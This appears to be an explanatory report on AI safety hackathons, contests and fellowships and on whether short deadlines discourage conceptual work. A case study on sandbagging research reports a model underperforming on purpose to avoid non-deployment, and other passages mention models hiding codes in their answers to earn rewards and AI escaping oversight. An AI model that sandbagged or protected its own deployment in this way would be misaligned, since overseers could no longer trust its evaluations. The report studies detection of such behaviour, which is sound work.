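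Longer projects can also bring theory and experiment together. Benjamin Kolb's team worked on soft optimization, which limits how hard a system pursues an imperfect goal. One version, quantilization, takes the actions that a trusted policy might choose, keeps the highest-scoring fraction and picks among them at random. Theorists liked the idea, but few people had tested it. The team struggled to find suitable tests before settling on two, one with a language model. The team's versions of quantilization beat a standard method in both. The table lists the project as a mitigation, but it began with a conceptual proposal.

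Even with three months, at least one team still felt pressure to find something quick. The team was interested in AI control but decided that the field required too much experimental infrastructure to start there. It began with simple classifiers meant to detect deception from a model's activations, and submitted a workshop paper after about six weeks. It started building an AI control test only near the end.

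### When projects changed along the way

Another reason for the amount of conceptual work may be that some projects planned empirical work but ended up with conceptual outputs. Chris Leong proposed training AI advisors to imitate wise people, while leaving room for conceptual contributions, and his project produced an argument that AI wisdom deserves more research. Lukasz Bartoszcze planned to study how a model's safety varies between languages, and his team produced the review of steering methods. Without these two projects, the camp would have had five conceptual outputs, or 19 percent.

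A longer program gives people time to realize that a question needs more thought. It also gives experiments more time to run into problems, which may leave an essay or review as the easiest thing to finish. It isn't clear from the summaries which happened here.

Theoretical plans can also shrink. One team hoped to prove mathematically that people could never keep a fully autonomous AI system under control. By April it had taken what it called an exploratory step, studying which factors determine the resources needed for control.

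At least four proposals led to no listed output, two of them on evaluation, one on a mitigation and one on campaigning. If all four had finished as planned, conceptual projects would have made up 23 percent of the total instead of 26, so dropouts explain little of the difference from the sprints.

Topics also ranged widely the following year. *AI Safety Camp 11* offered a project to formalize the argument that AI systems might escape human oversight by moving to new architectures, along with experiments on collusion between AI agents and a plan for a YouTube channel.

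### A summer program with other people's projects

EleutherAI, a group that does open-source AI research, first ran its Summer of Open AI Research in August 2025. The program included 12 projects from researchers at several organizations, including Cohere and Apart. More than 500 people applied and 142 got places. Two projects stopped after the first week, and 99 participants were still active at the end. Some teams continued for months afterward.

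The program produced at least four workshop papers, on piano music, audio compression, models' trouble with spatial relations in images, and a guardrail against hallucinations. Only the guardrail paper clearly relates to safety, and none of the four is conceptual. Since the program was for AI research in general, this is weak evidence about what safety newcomers would choose. It does show how much the range of results depends on which researchers supply the projects.

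### Separating time from everything else

If the eight conceptual projects had been distributed at random among the 88 sprint and camp projects, the camp would have had seven or more of them about once in a thousand times, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference. But the camp also had leaders with established research interests, organizers willing to accept theory and campaigning, and applicants who had read the proposals before joining. Any of these could have widened the range of topics.

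SPAR runs for a similar length of time and recruits in a similar way, but only about 5 percent of its projects were listed under philosophy of AI. Even if some conceptual projects sit under its other headings, a gap that large suggests project selection matters a good deal.

Time may still influence that selection. Demski could hardly have given weekly lectures at a weekend event, and a leader with three months can propose a problem that would be hopeless in two days. But unlike the teams in the toy model, the newcomers who joined his project did not choose it based on a deadline.

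A randomized comparison would isolate the effect. Organizers would give all applicants to a single program the same broad brief and access to mentors and money, and let them choose their own problems. Before choosing, each team would be told its randomly assigned schedule: 25 hours over a weekend, 25 hours over five weeks, or 125 hours over five weeks. Comparing the two 25-hour groups would show the effect of spreading out the work, and comparing the two five-week groups would show the effect of more hours. Someone who did not know which schedule each team had would classify both its initial plan and its final report, so that teams that gave up would still count.

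With the usual statistical standards, detecting a rise in conceptual projects from 5 to 15 percent would take about 140 teams per group. Detecting a difference as large as the one between the sprints and the camp would take only about 30. The June 2026 hackathon drew 216 entries, so enough teams probably exist, though finding mentors for them all would be harder. An easier first step would be to ask applicants what they would work on if given a randomly chosen amount of time, as Myers and Tham did with imaginary grants. Their answers may be more ambitious than what they would actually do.

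## Short events for theoretical, conceptual and policy questions

Several contests and short events have set questions that people can answer without running an experiment. They lasted from two days to several months, and all had fixed deadlines. Two contests on conceptual problems drew 315 entries between them, and nearly all the prizes went to proposals, arguments or proofs, which suggests that deadlines alone don't push people toward experiments. Both contests ran longer than a weekend, though, and the shorter events are less clear exceptions to the tendency toward experiments.

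### A contest run on counterexamples

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center invited anyone to propose, by February 15, a way of training the AI system in the diamond problem to report what was really in the vault. The center had already described situations in which every method it knew of would fail. *Prizes for ELK proposals* (ELK is short for "eliciting latent knowledge") offered at least $5,000 for any proposal that worked in all of them, even if it would fail in some new situation and so didn't solve the problem.

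Sam Marks won $20,000, the largest award in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. His approach considers a thief who puts up a screen showing a film of the diamond. The screen takes a second to go up on the first attempt, half a second on the next, and so on, until on the tenth it goes up between two frames of video. The ninth and tenth attempts are almost identical, so a truthful system should describe them in almost the same way. A system that reports what a viewer would believe will instead report that the diamond is missing in the ninth and safe in the tenth. One could therefore penalize a system whose answers change sharply when the world has hardly changed.

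To apply the penalty, the trainers need to know when the world has hardly changed, but they can't see into the vault. They could instead check whether the system's activations have hardly changed, but this could penalize truthful answers if the system stores what it knows as sentences. Inserting "not" into "the diamond is in the vault" barely changes the sentence, even though it now describes a very different world. A truthful system's answers would therefore change sharply after a tiny internal change, which is what the penalty discourages. Finding this flaw took a few minutes of reasoning about an imagined system and no code.

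In another group of proposals, each repair forced the judges to find a harder counterexample. A truthful system can distinguish two situations that look identical on camera, so its answers should vary more than a viewer's beliefs do. Some entrants suggested rewarding that variety, and others looked for a reward that would be harder to cheat:

| Proposal | How a system could earn the reward without telling the truth | Award |
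|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary more | Pick at random among the situations that fit the picture | Honorable mention |
| Reward answers that are useful to a second AI system | Hide a code in the wording | Honorable mention |
| The same, with limits on wording and checks for consistency | Hide the code in claims about details that nobody can check | Prize |

The last version earned more because breaking it required the extra assumption that the world contains enough loose details to carry the code. The center gave the example of whatever is happening on the dark side of the moon.

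### What the center got for its money

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals, 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, totaling $274,000. Nobody won the $50,000 that the rules allowed for an especially promising new idea. The number and quality of the entries surprised the center. Most explored approaches it had already considered, but several contained tricks or counterexamples it hadn't seen. The center admitted to many "fuzzy judgment calls" and to slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and said it had no time to correct its mistakes.

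Contest entrants could get unusually quick feedback by emailing an outline. If the center had time, it told them whether the outline qualified, might qualify or was on the wrong track. In the comments on the LessWrong version of *Prizes for ELK proposals*, one person lost little by posting two rough proposals that the center thought its existing counterexamples already covered.

In the toy model, this makes each attempt at a conceptual question much shorter. Suppose setup still takes 30 hours, but each attempt now takes two and has a 16 percent chance of success, the share of entries that won a prize. A team with 40 hours gets five attempts and a 58 percent chance of a result, instead of one attempt and a 5 percent chance. The 16 percent is probably too high for beginners, since it comes from entries that people thought worth submitting. Quicker attempts also don't help a weekend team, which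 still runs out of time during setup.

Someone outside the center's research staff cowrote its report on the problem and logged her time. She spent about 100 hours on the report, then less than half an hour coming up with a rough idea for a solution, which she never had time to develop. Writing a report takes longer than reading one, but the proportions suggest that setup is the main obstacle. An organizer could move some of the setup before the event by sending out the reading two weeks early.

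Not all the winners were newcomers. They included Abram Demski, who later led the AI Safety Camp project on trust. Holden Karnofsky also entered, though he couldn't collect a prize because he sat on the center's board. In *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, he explained that the contest existed mostly to find people the center might hire. This helps explain why the center paid for ideas it already had, since rediscovering them in a few weeks shows some ability.

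The Alignment Research Center's own work then moved to a question that takes longer to answer. In a later post, the center announced a paper on formalizing the presumption of independence, which is roughly the habit of treating quantities as unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise. The center described this formalization as an open problem central to its approach to latent knowledge.

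### A proof that a reader can check in minutes

AI Alignment Awards ran two contests from late 2022 until May 1, 2023, and said newcomers were its main audience. One was about goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its abilities in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. The other was about the shutdown problem, which is how to design an agent that won't resist being switched off. Entrants wrote up to 500 words and could attach longer documents.

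Seven of the 118 entries won final prizes of $5,000 to $16,000, totaling $61,000. Elliott Thornley won the largest for two theorems about why useful agents tend to either resist shutdown or seek it, and a proposed way to avoid both. Maximilian Snyder won $11,000 for an impossibility result, a good example of theoretical work that a judge can assess quickly.

Snyder considered two conditions on an agent's preferences. Let S be the event that someone shuts the agent down, and let U be the value the agent is supposed to pursue:

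- If P(S | A) = P(S | B) and E(U | A) > E(U | B), the agent prefers action A to action B. In words, when two actions carry the same chance of shutdown, it takes the one with the higher expected value.
- If E(U | A, S) > E(U | B, S) and E(U | A, not S) > E(U | B, not S), the agent prefers A to B. In words, it takes an action that is better both if shutdown happens and if it doesn't, so it never gives up value just to change the chance of shutdown.

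Both sound reasonable, but no agent can satisfy both in every situation without preferring things in a circle. These invented numbers show why:

| Action | Chance of shutdown | Value if shut down | Value if not | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| B | 90% | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| C | 10% | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| D | 10% | 11 | 1 | 2 |

A and B carry the same chance of shutdown and A has the higher expected value, so the agent prefers A to B. B is better than C whether or not shutdown happens (1 against 0, and 11 against 10), so the agent prefers B to C. By the same two steps, it prefers C to D and D to A, so whichever option it picks, it would rather have another.

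The proof shows that any solution to the shutdown problem has to give up one of the conditions, though it doesn't provide a solution itself. Nate Soares, one of the judges, expected this to be useful because people can ask which condition a new proposal drops and why. The argument takes a few minutes to check but may have taken far longer to find. The contest was open for months, so it provides little evidence about whether anyone could find the argument in a weekend.

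The judges were also willing to reward ideas they didn't expect to work. According to AI Alignment Awards, John Wentworth thought Thane Ruthenis's proposal on goal misgeneralization was not particularly promising but showed an unusually strong grasp of part of the problem. It won $11,000. Ruthenis had also won a prize in the latent knowledge contest, which suggests that fairly few people do well in these contests. Even in this contest, one of the seven prizes went to an evaluation paper by Ethan Perez and three colleagues, who had used language models to write 154 test datasets.

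Commenters criticized the choice of judges before the contests closed. Two thought machine learning researchers would find the panel odd because its members had published so little at the field's main conferences. The organizers replied that they had picked people who had thought hard about these two problems, which were still too loosely defined for precise grading criteria. A third commenter, who had written papers on corrigibility (an AI system's openness to correction and shutdown), associated two of the judges with the view that alignment needs a scientific revolution. He considered the technical side of corrigibility mostly solved and wanted essays on policy. If specialists disagree about whether a problem is open, the choice of judges can determine which entries look like progress.

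### Two weeks on agency and a weekend on physics

The Agency Foundations Challenge, which used Apart Research's Alignment Jam format, ran from September 8 to 24, 2023, with $10,000 in prizes. Its organizers thought that AI safety researchers often confuse human agency with autonomy or with getting what one wants. They used "agency" to mean people's ability to affect the world and keep affecting it, together with their experience of being in control.

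One suggested project was to challenge the idea that good intentions, truthfulness or interpretability are enough to make an AI system safe. A team could do this with a counterexample, much as in the latent knowledge contest. For example, an AI adviser might never state a falsehood and be so reliable that everyone follows its advice without thinking. After a generation, nobody could run a hospital or a government without it. If that counts as a loss of agency, truthfulness is not enough to protect people's agency.

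An entry like this would be harder to judge than one on the diamond problem, where everyone agrees that the diamond is either in the vault or not. A critic could reply that people who can stop taking advice whenever they like have lost nothing, and a judge would have to settle what agency means before scoring the entry. Other suggestions involved data, such as working out what an AI system can learn about agency from people's behavior. A team that got stuck on the definition could therefore switch to an experiment, and would have time to do so in two weeks.

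Apart's physics hackathon kept the usual weekend, July 25–27, 2025, and changed the brief. In Apart Research's *AI Safety x Physics Grand Challenge*, the organizers argued that interpretability in particular needed stronger theory. They set out five problem areas:

- the gap between theory and practice in interpretability;
- how models learn and generalize;
- mathematical models of the structure in data;
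- quantitative limits on how AI systems behave;
- scaling laws and sudden changes as models grow.

Teams could enter a conventional project or a written "exploration", such as a proposal for a physics-based solution or a review connecting an idea in physics to one in machine learning. The organizers meant the written track partly for people with less background, who could pair up with a team doing a project. They expected the projects to produce small theoretical advances, or evidence for or against an existing idea. At least 11 mentors were available. If Apart gave teams computing credits, as it usually does, the credits would still have made an experiment the easier option.

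Suppose a physicist notices that some models memorize their training data for a long time and then abruptly start to generalize, and compares this to water freezing. Writing up the comparison takes an afternoon. To be more than an analogy, it has to yield a prediction that a small experiment could check, for example that the time before the change depends in a particular way on the amount of data. The organizers warned against treating an analogy as a universal law, and a judge would have difficulty catching that mistake in a purely written entry. In this field, a good theoretical project may well turn into an experiment because the theory needs testing, regardless of the deadline.

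Both briefs invited conceptual work, which is more than most sprints do, but an invitation is no evidence of how many teams accepted it.

### Two days with the history of treaties

The Alva Myrdal Centre, which studies nuclear disarmament at Uppsala University, held an online sprint on arms control and AI governance in April 2026. Its call for applications, *Research Sprint* (2026), offered teams of two to four people a list of prepared questions, such as whether strict inspections discourage countries from joining a treaty. After two days, the teams presented a blog post, a policy brief or a data visualization. About 60 people took part, according to the center's *Programme* (2026), and some presented their work at its conference in June.

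None of these products needs an AI model or any code, but nearly all the published work relies on the center's database of arms control agreements. Like starter code at a technical hackathon, the database let a team answer a small new question the same day.

Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Sealed*, asked why countries sign agreements but then fail to ratify them. Using data on 128 agreements, they tested whether ratification was related to the number of verification mechanisms, provisions for compliance and disputes, or whether the agreement was bilateral or multilateral. They found no statistically significant relationship for any of these factors, and said they were most confident in this negative result.

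A sample of 128 would usually reveal a correlation of about 0.25 or more, so treaty design could still have a weaker effect. The team's alternative explanation, that domestic politics decides the matter, comes from earlier research and individual cases. The lesson the team draws for AI is that declarations are easy to make, but binding rules need lasting domestic support. The team noted that the comparison is imperfect because companies, unlike armies, can move to countries with laxer rules.

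Other teams also drew on weapons agreements to answer questions about AI. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) classified 99 verification mechanisms and found that in agreements between two countries, the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 cases. Institutions carried out 21 percent of all inspections, but nine of the 13 that followed a challenge. The paper recommended that governments start by overseeing AI laboratories directly while preparing an international inspectorate. The counts are easy to verify, but the recommendation depends on a laboratory being enough like a rival state, which can't be checked against the database because it contains no laboratories.

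In *Trust but Quantify*, Miars, Riley and colleagues (2026) scored 31 agreements on six features of their verification systems and built a tool that lets users change the weight of each feature. This is a sensible way to handle a conceptual disagreement in two days, because the team didn't have to settle it. Readers who think access matters more than independence can adjust the weights and see how the ranking changes. Schwab's *Arms Control Trigger Mechanisms* is narrower still, covering only what sets off an inspection in agreements that include the United States, Russia or China.

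Governance events can also be as practical as technical sprints. *The Technical AI Governance Challenge* is the Montréal AI safety, ethics, and governance community's local page for an Apart hackathon held from January 30 to February 1, 2026. All 20 of its suggestions begin with "design", "build", "create" or "develop". A few, such as a framework for assessing the risks of research that could be misused, might lead to a document, but otherwise the organizers ask for tools, monitoring systems and empirical research. The governance weekend of March 2023 drew mostly policy papers, so an event's subject predicts the kind of work people submit less well than the organizers' instructions do.

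At another of Apart's policy sprints, participants looked for weaknesses in A Narrow Path, a treaty proposal from the campaign group Control AI. The proposal relies on national regulators that are independent of politicians, and one participant argued that this would fail in China. A regulator under pressure might overlook one underreported training run and then another, much as local governments had once disabled air quality monitors to protect their industries. This is again a search for counterexamples, and the air quality case is evidence that they are realistic. The search also led to a fix, which was to rely on competence and outside verification instead of independence, as China's civil nuclear sector does.

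### What makes room for an argument, and what it costs

The events that produced the most conceptual work by a deadline gave entrants a precisely stated problem. Someone has to write that statement, and stating the diamond problem took a long report and a list of nine features that make it hard. Because the problem is given to them, entrants get little practice at finding problems, and anyone who thinks it is badly posed has nothing obvious to submit.

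They also had a quick way to reject bad answers, because a counterexample can rule one out in minutes. A proposal that survives every known counterexample may still be wrong, though, and the test could also reject a method that would help with real AI systems. The center wanted a method that would work in the worst case, and it said that such cases might never come up in practice. For one group of prizewinning proposals, it wasn't sure that the system in its own counterexample could feasibly run.

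The test depends on expert judges, because a newcomer who proposes a familiar idea needs to hear from someone who knows how it fails. Few people can do this, and both contests relied on small groups with similar views. Junior researchers can read entries first, as they did for AI Alignment Awards, but they may be the least able to recognize an unusual idea.

Credit for partial and negative results lets people submit something honest when they haven't solved the problem, but it also means organizers pay for many ideas that won't work. Open Philanthropy, a funder, recommended a $75,000 grant for the shutdown contest alone. The contest's final prizes came to $39,000, compared with $2,000 for Apart's physics weekend. Organizers also have to separate useful failures from uninformative ones. Snyder's proof rules something out for good, while a null result from a small dataset may only mean that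 the team had too little data.

Some problems still don't suit short events because their answers can't be checked quickly. Nobody can quickly reject a bad account of agency while people disagree about what "agency" means. A new mathematical framework, such as one for the presumption of independence, may look fine for a year before someone finds an important case it can't handle. Many policy claims are about the future. One essay from the Uppsala sprint, published by the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), argues that countries should form a coalition on military AI now, before armies depend on the technology too much to accept limits. A team can make that case in two days, but it could take many years to learn whether it was right.

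## What continues after the event, and who is selected

Most sprint teams stop working on their project once they submit a report. Apart Research invites some teams to continue, first in a program called the Studio and then in a Fellowship. Selection for these programs could strengthen or weaken any preference for experiments in the weekend sprints, depending on what each program requires.

### From a weekend report to a fellowship

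Apart Research describes a sprint of 48 hours, a Studio of four to six weeks and a Fellowship of four to six months. The Studio has two parts:

| Stage | Length | What participants produce | What Apart then decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 48 hours | A short report | Whether to invite the team to apply to the Studio |
| Studio: blog post | About 2 weeks | A polished post based on the report | Whether to admit the people who wrote it |
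| Studio: proposal (optional) | About 4 weeks | A research proposal, possibly for a funder | Whether to invite the team to the Fellowship |
| Fellowship | 4 to 6 months | Usually a conference paper | |

Invited teams have 13 to 15 days to submit the post. Apart Research asks for a meaningful improvement on the hackathon entry and suggests cutting jargon, improving plots, explaining how the work differs from the most similar earlier work, adding samples, analyzing the uncertainty in the results and discussing limitations.

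A team with a conceptual report could do about half of what is on Apart's list. It could compare its argument with earlier ones and admit where it is weak, but it has no samples to add. Answering the strongest objection would often improve the report most, and the closest item on the list is "additional analysis".

Apart also warns teams that if they try to improve their methods, they will probably take on too much. That is sensible advice for people who have jobs and two weeks for the project, but some projects, such as the 2022 one on resistance to bad training data, need a better method more than anything else.

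The proposal stage may suit conceptual work better, because a proposal is mostly reasoning about what is worth doing. Apart Research's *Understanding Apart Lab Studio* states that the goals are to let participants test whether research suits them and practice writing proposals and grant applications. Apart may then invite the teams whose proposals fit it best to continue, and it looks for people who work well remotely and have enough time. It sometimes invites reliable people to join another team even if it turns down their own proposal. A newcomer with a theoretical question might therefore stay in the program by working on somebody else's experiment.

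### Why the totals give no pass rate

In November 2025, Apart Research published these totals:

- more than 5,000 participants in 45 hackathons;
- 485 research reports;
- 45 people supported in the Studio;
- 105 fellows;
- 22 peer-reviewed papers;
- 30 placements at more than 20 organizations.

Dividing each number by the one before it gives absurd results, such as more than two fellows for every person in the Studio. The Fellowship began in 2023, and Apart added the Studio only in late 2024, so most of the fellows can't have come through the Studio.

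The totals also count different things. Some count reports or papers, which usually have several authors, and the others count people. There was about one report for every ten participants, because people work in teams and many never finish.

Someone who entered a sprint in October 2025 would also have had little time to publish a paper by November. The 30 placements may be an undercount, because Apart kept little data on participants at local sites, and organizers had told it of several career changes there. But some of the 30 would have found jobs in AI safety anyway.

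To calculate a real pass rate, Apart would have to follow all of one year's entrants for perhaps two years. If it also recorded what kind of project each person started with, it could check whether people who submit arguments are less likely to advance.

### What happens to other hackathon projects

Researchers have studied what happens after software hackathons in much more detail. In *One-off Events?*, Mahmoud, Dey and colleagues (2022) examined 22,183 projects from Devpost, a website where hackathon teams post their work. The teams had created 581,579 code files during the events, and 28.8 percent of these later turned up in other projects. Most of the reuse was in small projects, and less than a tenth of the reused files went into large ones.

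Few of the teams seem to have planned this. Mahmoud and colleagues surveyed 298 participants, who were mostly satisfied with their projects but had little intention of continuing them. Only about 15 percent of those whose code had appeared elsewhere knew about it. About 30 percent of all respondents had reused an idea from the event. These figures may not be typical, because fewer than 3 percent of the people invited gave usable answers.

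The figures are lower for teams that keep working on their own project. *The 2nd Workshop on Hacking and Making at Time-Bounded Events* (Pe-Than and Nolte, 2018) includes an earlier count in which 11.5 percent of projects had later commits (saved changes) on the code-sharing site GitHub. Among projects with a public repository, the figure was 21.2 percent. The two percentages imply that only a little over half the projects had a public repository, so 11.5 percent probably underestimates how many continued.

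*What Happens to All These Hackathon Projects?* (Nolte, Chounta and Herbsleb, 2020) drew on a month of Devpost events and found some later activity in more than a third of projects, but only about 5 percent continued for more than five months. *Do Hackathon Projects Change the World?* (It Will Never Work in Theory, 2021), a summary of research on 11,889 projects from American student hackathons, similarly reports that 7 percent had any activity six months after the event.

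All of these measures would miss some of what matters in research:

| Measure | Result | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies of code files in other projects | 28.8% of files | An idea that someone else programs from scratch |
| Later commits | 11.5% of projects | Work that moves to a new repository or into a paper |
| Activity after five months | About 5% of projects | A question that the team has already answered |
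| Participants who reused an idea | About 30% of respondents | Use of the idea by anyone outside the team |

A conceptual report without code would count as abandoned under the first three measures, even if another researcher later wrote a paper based on it. Comparing kinds of sprint project with these measures would therefore show that experiments last longer, whether or not they do. The measures can also overstate how many projects continue, because one corrected typo counts as a later commit and a copied file might be a login page.

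Most of the evidence comes from students building websites and phone apps, so it is a poor guide to research sprints. *HackRep* (Halmans, Paganini and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer dataset of 100,356 hackathon repositories, of which a classifier identified only 449 as scientific. The classifier probably missed some, but scientific projects are clearly rare in the data. Halmans and colleagues list whether work from scientific hackathons continues as an open question.

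Nolte and colleagues found that winning a prize was associated with a project continuing in the short term but not in the long term. Projects lasted longer when team members had varied skills that matched the project and wanted it to reach more people. Intense activity just after the event was associated with a lower chance of lasting. If research teams behave similarly, a prize and a polished blog post two weeks later give organizers who are deciding whom to support only weak evidence about who will still be working on the problem in six months.

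Participants' stated plans don't reliably predict whether they will continue either. Pe-Than and Nolte's report also describes a study of five teams in which about 70 percent of members meant to continue, but none of the original members did. The planning guide *How to organize an in-person, online or hybrid hackathon* (2020) notes that most participants may not want to continue and recommends that organizers find and support those who do. The Studio's two-week task is one way to find them, since people who have lost interest are unlikely to complete it.

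### One project, from a weekend to a paper

The best-documented project to go through this process began at the June 2024 deception hackathon and dealt with sandbagging, in which an AI model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Developers and governments use such tests to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, so a model that sandbags could be released with abilities nobody knows about.

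Cam Tice, a recent biology graduate, had never led an AI safety project before. He and four teammates thought that sandbagging, where a model pretends to be incapable, might be easier to disrupt than answering correctly. If so, small random changes to a model's parameters could break the pretense before they damaged the underlying ability. A sandbagging model might then improve for a while as the changes grew larger, while an honest model should only get worse.

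They tried this on two small open models that they had told to underperform, and both improved. In a comment that Kran and Vaidheeswaran quote, Tice said it had taken him about 40 hours to put together a team, test the idea and present the findings.

In the comments on the announcement, the team later reported that the method also worked on models given extra training to underperform. It could not yet recover a model's full ability, so they saw it mainly as a warning sign. Another commenter objected that the effect might not appear in a model trained to withstand noise.

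A paper followed in December 2024, and the team revised it a year later. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, tested eight models. They gave each model a set of questions without noise, then repeated the test at about 100 increasing levels of noise. They did this with five different random patterns and calculated

φ = m / b,

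where b is the score without noise and m is the best score with it. A value well above 1 suggests that the model was holding back. On a set of general-knowledge questions, a small Llama model had a φ of 1.06 when it was trying and 1.45 when it had instructions to fail. On school science questions, the values for one of Microsoft's Phi-3 models were 1.03 and 10.3.

Because m is the best of roughly 500 scores, even an honest model will sometimes get a high value by chance. The highest honest value in the main results was 1.14, and the lowest value for a sandbagging model was 1.18, although on a different test. This gap leaves little room for a single cutoff that works everywhere. Tice and colleagues also tested a simple classifier on models it had not seen, and it still identified 96 percent of cases correctly.

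In the most interesting test, Mistral Large, a much bigger model, was not instructed to fail. It was given a note from its developers warning that they would not deploy it if it did too well at mathematics. It then solved only 20 of 30 school problems, and in some of its reasoning it wrote that it was answering wrongly to protect its deployment. Two of the noisy versions solved all 30. This is Tice and colleagues' only case of sandbagging without instructions, and they say they don't know whether the method would work on sandbagging learned during a model's original training.

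Taylor, Black and colleagues later reproduced the original effect and thought the method promising, but found no strong evidence that it would have changed the outcome of their blinded test (*Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, 2025). Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues use it as a standard baseline for their own method (*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, 2026).

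The paper took far more than the weekend. Five more authors joined, including Teun van der Weij, who had led the work that first formally defined sandbagging. The career organization 80,000 Hours funded Tice, the US National Science Foundation and the company Lambda provided computing, and Apart's staff helped with editing. Tice later founded Geodesic Research, which studies the safety of AI models' written reasoning. His teammate Prithviraj Singh Shahani now works at Anthropic.

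The paper's code is in a repository called "noise_injection_extended", apparently a successor to an earlier one. A researcher who counted later commits to the repository from the weekend might have wrongly concluded that the team had stopped working on the project.

The project also had an obvious next step at every stage, because the team could always add another model or another kind of sandbagging. A team developing an argument about what sandbagging is would find it harder to show that kind of progress in two weeks. But this is one of the successes Apart likes to mention, and it doesn't show how many equally good entries were dropped when the event ended.

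### How a small preference compounds

Suppose 500 teams enter a year's sprints, 400 with experiments and 100 with arguments, and the two groups are equally good. Reviewers slightly prefer work with something to show, such as a chart or a demonstration, so they admit 25 percent of the experiments and 20 percent of the arguments to the next stage, then apply the same rates at the stage after that. The table compares this with a stronger preference, in which 20 percent of experiments and 10 percent of arguments pass each time. All the numbers are invented.

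| Stage | Experiments, slight preference | Arguments | Share that are arguments | Experiments, strong preference | Arguments | Share that are arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 400 | 100 | 20% | 400 | 100 | 20% |
| Studio | 100 | 20 | 17% | 80 | 10 | 11% |
| Fellowship | 25 | 4 | 14% | 16 | 1 | 6% |

Each selection multiplies the ratio of arguments to experiments by the ratio of their pass rates. With the slight preference, this factor is 20/25, or 0.8, after one selection and 0.64 after two. With the strong preference, it is 0.5 after one and 0.25 after two. A slight preference at two stages therefore reduces the share of arguments by less than a third, so it could explain a near-total absence of conceptual work among fellows only if there were few arguments to begin with.

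The effect can continue into later years. If former fellows write the briefs and mentor the teams, the next 500 entries might have the same mix as the Fellowship, with 14 percent arguments. Two more selections with the same slight preference would then lower the share to 9 percent. The researcher John Wentworth makes a similar but broader argument about who stays in the field.

But a later stage can also undo the effect of an earlier one. Suppose proposal reviewers care most about reasoning, and accept 25 percent of the arguments that reach them but only 20 percent of the experiments. The Fellowship would then have 20 teams with experiments and five with arguments, and the share of teams with arguments would be back at 20 percent. This is a good reason to use different reviewers and criteria at each stage.

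The example also assumes that the two groups are equally good. If newcomers' arguments are usually worse than their experiments, a lower pass rate may mean that reviewers are judging them accurately. Organizers could check this by asking specialists to score a sample of rejected and advanced reports without knowing which were which.

Apart's numbers are probably still too small to show whether reviewers prefer some kinds of project over others. The 45 people in the Studio would make up about 15 teams of three. If 5 percent of entries were conceptual and reviewers had no preference, there would be a 46 percent chance that none of those teams had a conceptual project.

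### Why Apart lets many people in and few through

Apart Research says it deliberately built a program with "a wide entry and a narrow exit". Cost is an obvious reason. A hackathon for 300 people costs Apart about $12,500, or $42 each. It spends about $1,000 on each person in the Studio and $5,000 on each fellow, and its partners provide at least as much again in free computing. Giving all 300 a fellowship would cost $1.5 million, and many would not want one.

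Another reason is access, since many fellowships require people to move or leave a job before they know whether research suits them, whereas a remote sprint takes one weekend. In an earlier funding application, Apart Research argued that sprints and online fellowships were a neglected way to reach researchers around the world. Apart also prefers to judge people by what they produce rather than by their credentials. Philip Quirke, for example, was an IT professional with no AI experience who became a research lead at the AI company Martian after producing five papers.

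Judging people by their output is fairer to those without a degree or contacts, but someone whose main talent is noticing that everyone is asking the wrong question may have little to show after 48 hours. That person might do no better in a program that selects by credentials, though, and a sprint at least gets their report in front of a judge. The later stages also favor people with spare time.

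Apart expects most participants to leave early and says they still benefit, since they have done some research and have a report to show for it. That is a reasonable defense of selecting few people to continue, provided that those rejected after one weekend don't conclude they could never do research.

Local sites can widen access further at a modest cost. The Bogotá hub of the June 2026 hackathon spent about $3,430, or $104 per participant and $310 per report. Nearly half went on food. The budget also included travel support for people from other cities, some of whom slept in the rented house where the teams worked. These figures exclude the prizes, judging and online platform, which Apart paid for centrally, and the organizer's unpaid time.

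That unpaid time became the main limit on what happened afterward. The hub's organizer had a full-time job and used nights and weekends to talk individually with participants, point them to courses and send them openings for beginners. One of the speakers was discussing a local research group on AI control, but nobody had the job of keeping the others working.

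## What newcomers learn to count as alignment work

Many people who enter a weekend sprint have done no other AI safety research. If they spend the weekend building a benchmark, they might reasonably conclude that alignment is mostly about building benchmarks. There is much less evidence on whether people draw such conclusions than on what they submit.

### What participants knew beforehand

In Bogotá, 13 of the hub's 33 participants answered a survey before the event. Nine of them had at most taken a course or read about AI safety, including two with no exposure at all, and only two had published in the field. Participants at the Mexican hubs were even less experienced. AI Safety México counted 65, mostly students or people early in their careers, and none had done AI safety research before. Newcomers have few other examples to compare with their first project, so it could influence them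 more than it would influence an experienced researcher.

Many did arrive with expectations, though. The clearest change in participants' thinking that the organizers in Mexico report is a shift from what they call an "industry MVP mindset" to a research question. That shift concerns what research is, much more than which problems belong to alignment. A team that planned to launch a deepfake detector, and instead measured how often existing detectors fail, would have learned something useful about research, but not whether deepfakes have much to do with alignment.

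Daniel Hernández, a mentor in Guadalajara, said that by the final presentations participants could identify where their solution failed and what they had assumed. AI Safety México quotes him as saying they had come to understand interpretability, evaluations and unwanted model behaviors, but an editor probably supplied that list, since it appears in square brackets. Janeth Valdivia, who ran operations, recalled that people who had known little about the field were discussing AI control by the end of the weekend.

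These are organizers' impressions, chosen for a public report, and nobody tested what participants had understood. If the bracketed list is accurate, participants learned about two of the kinds of work that sprints are supposed to favor. But the Mexican project that Apart selected for its Fellowship combined a study of a country's vulnerability with a proposal for regulation, so anyone who noticed which team advanced would have learned that policy counts too. One participant in Bogotá was pleased to have discovered "a topic I never thought would be my interest", so a weekend can also broaden someone's idea of the field.

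### A study of what people come to believe

No published study appears to have compared participants' ideas of alignment before and after a short program. The nearest measurement is in BlueDot Impact's *2022 ai alignment course impact*, which followed the careers of 342 people who took BlueDot's course. It estimates that 18 were working on AI safety when they were accepted and that 123 were working on it roughly full-time by early 2024. The study had no comparison group, and the count does not show whether the course taught people to see alignment as a problem of measurement or of philosophy.

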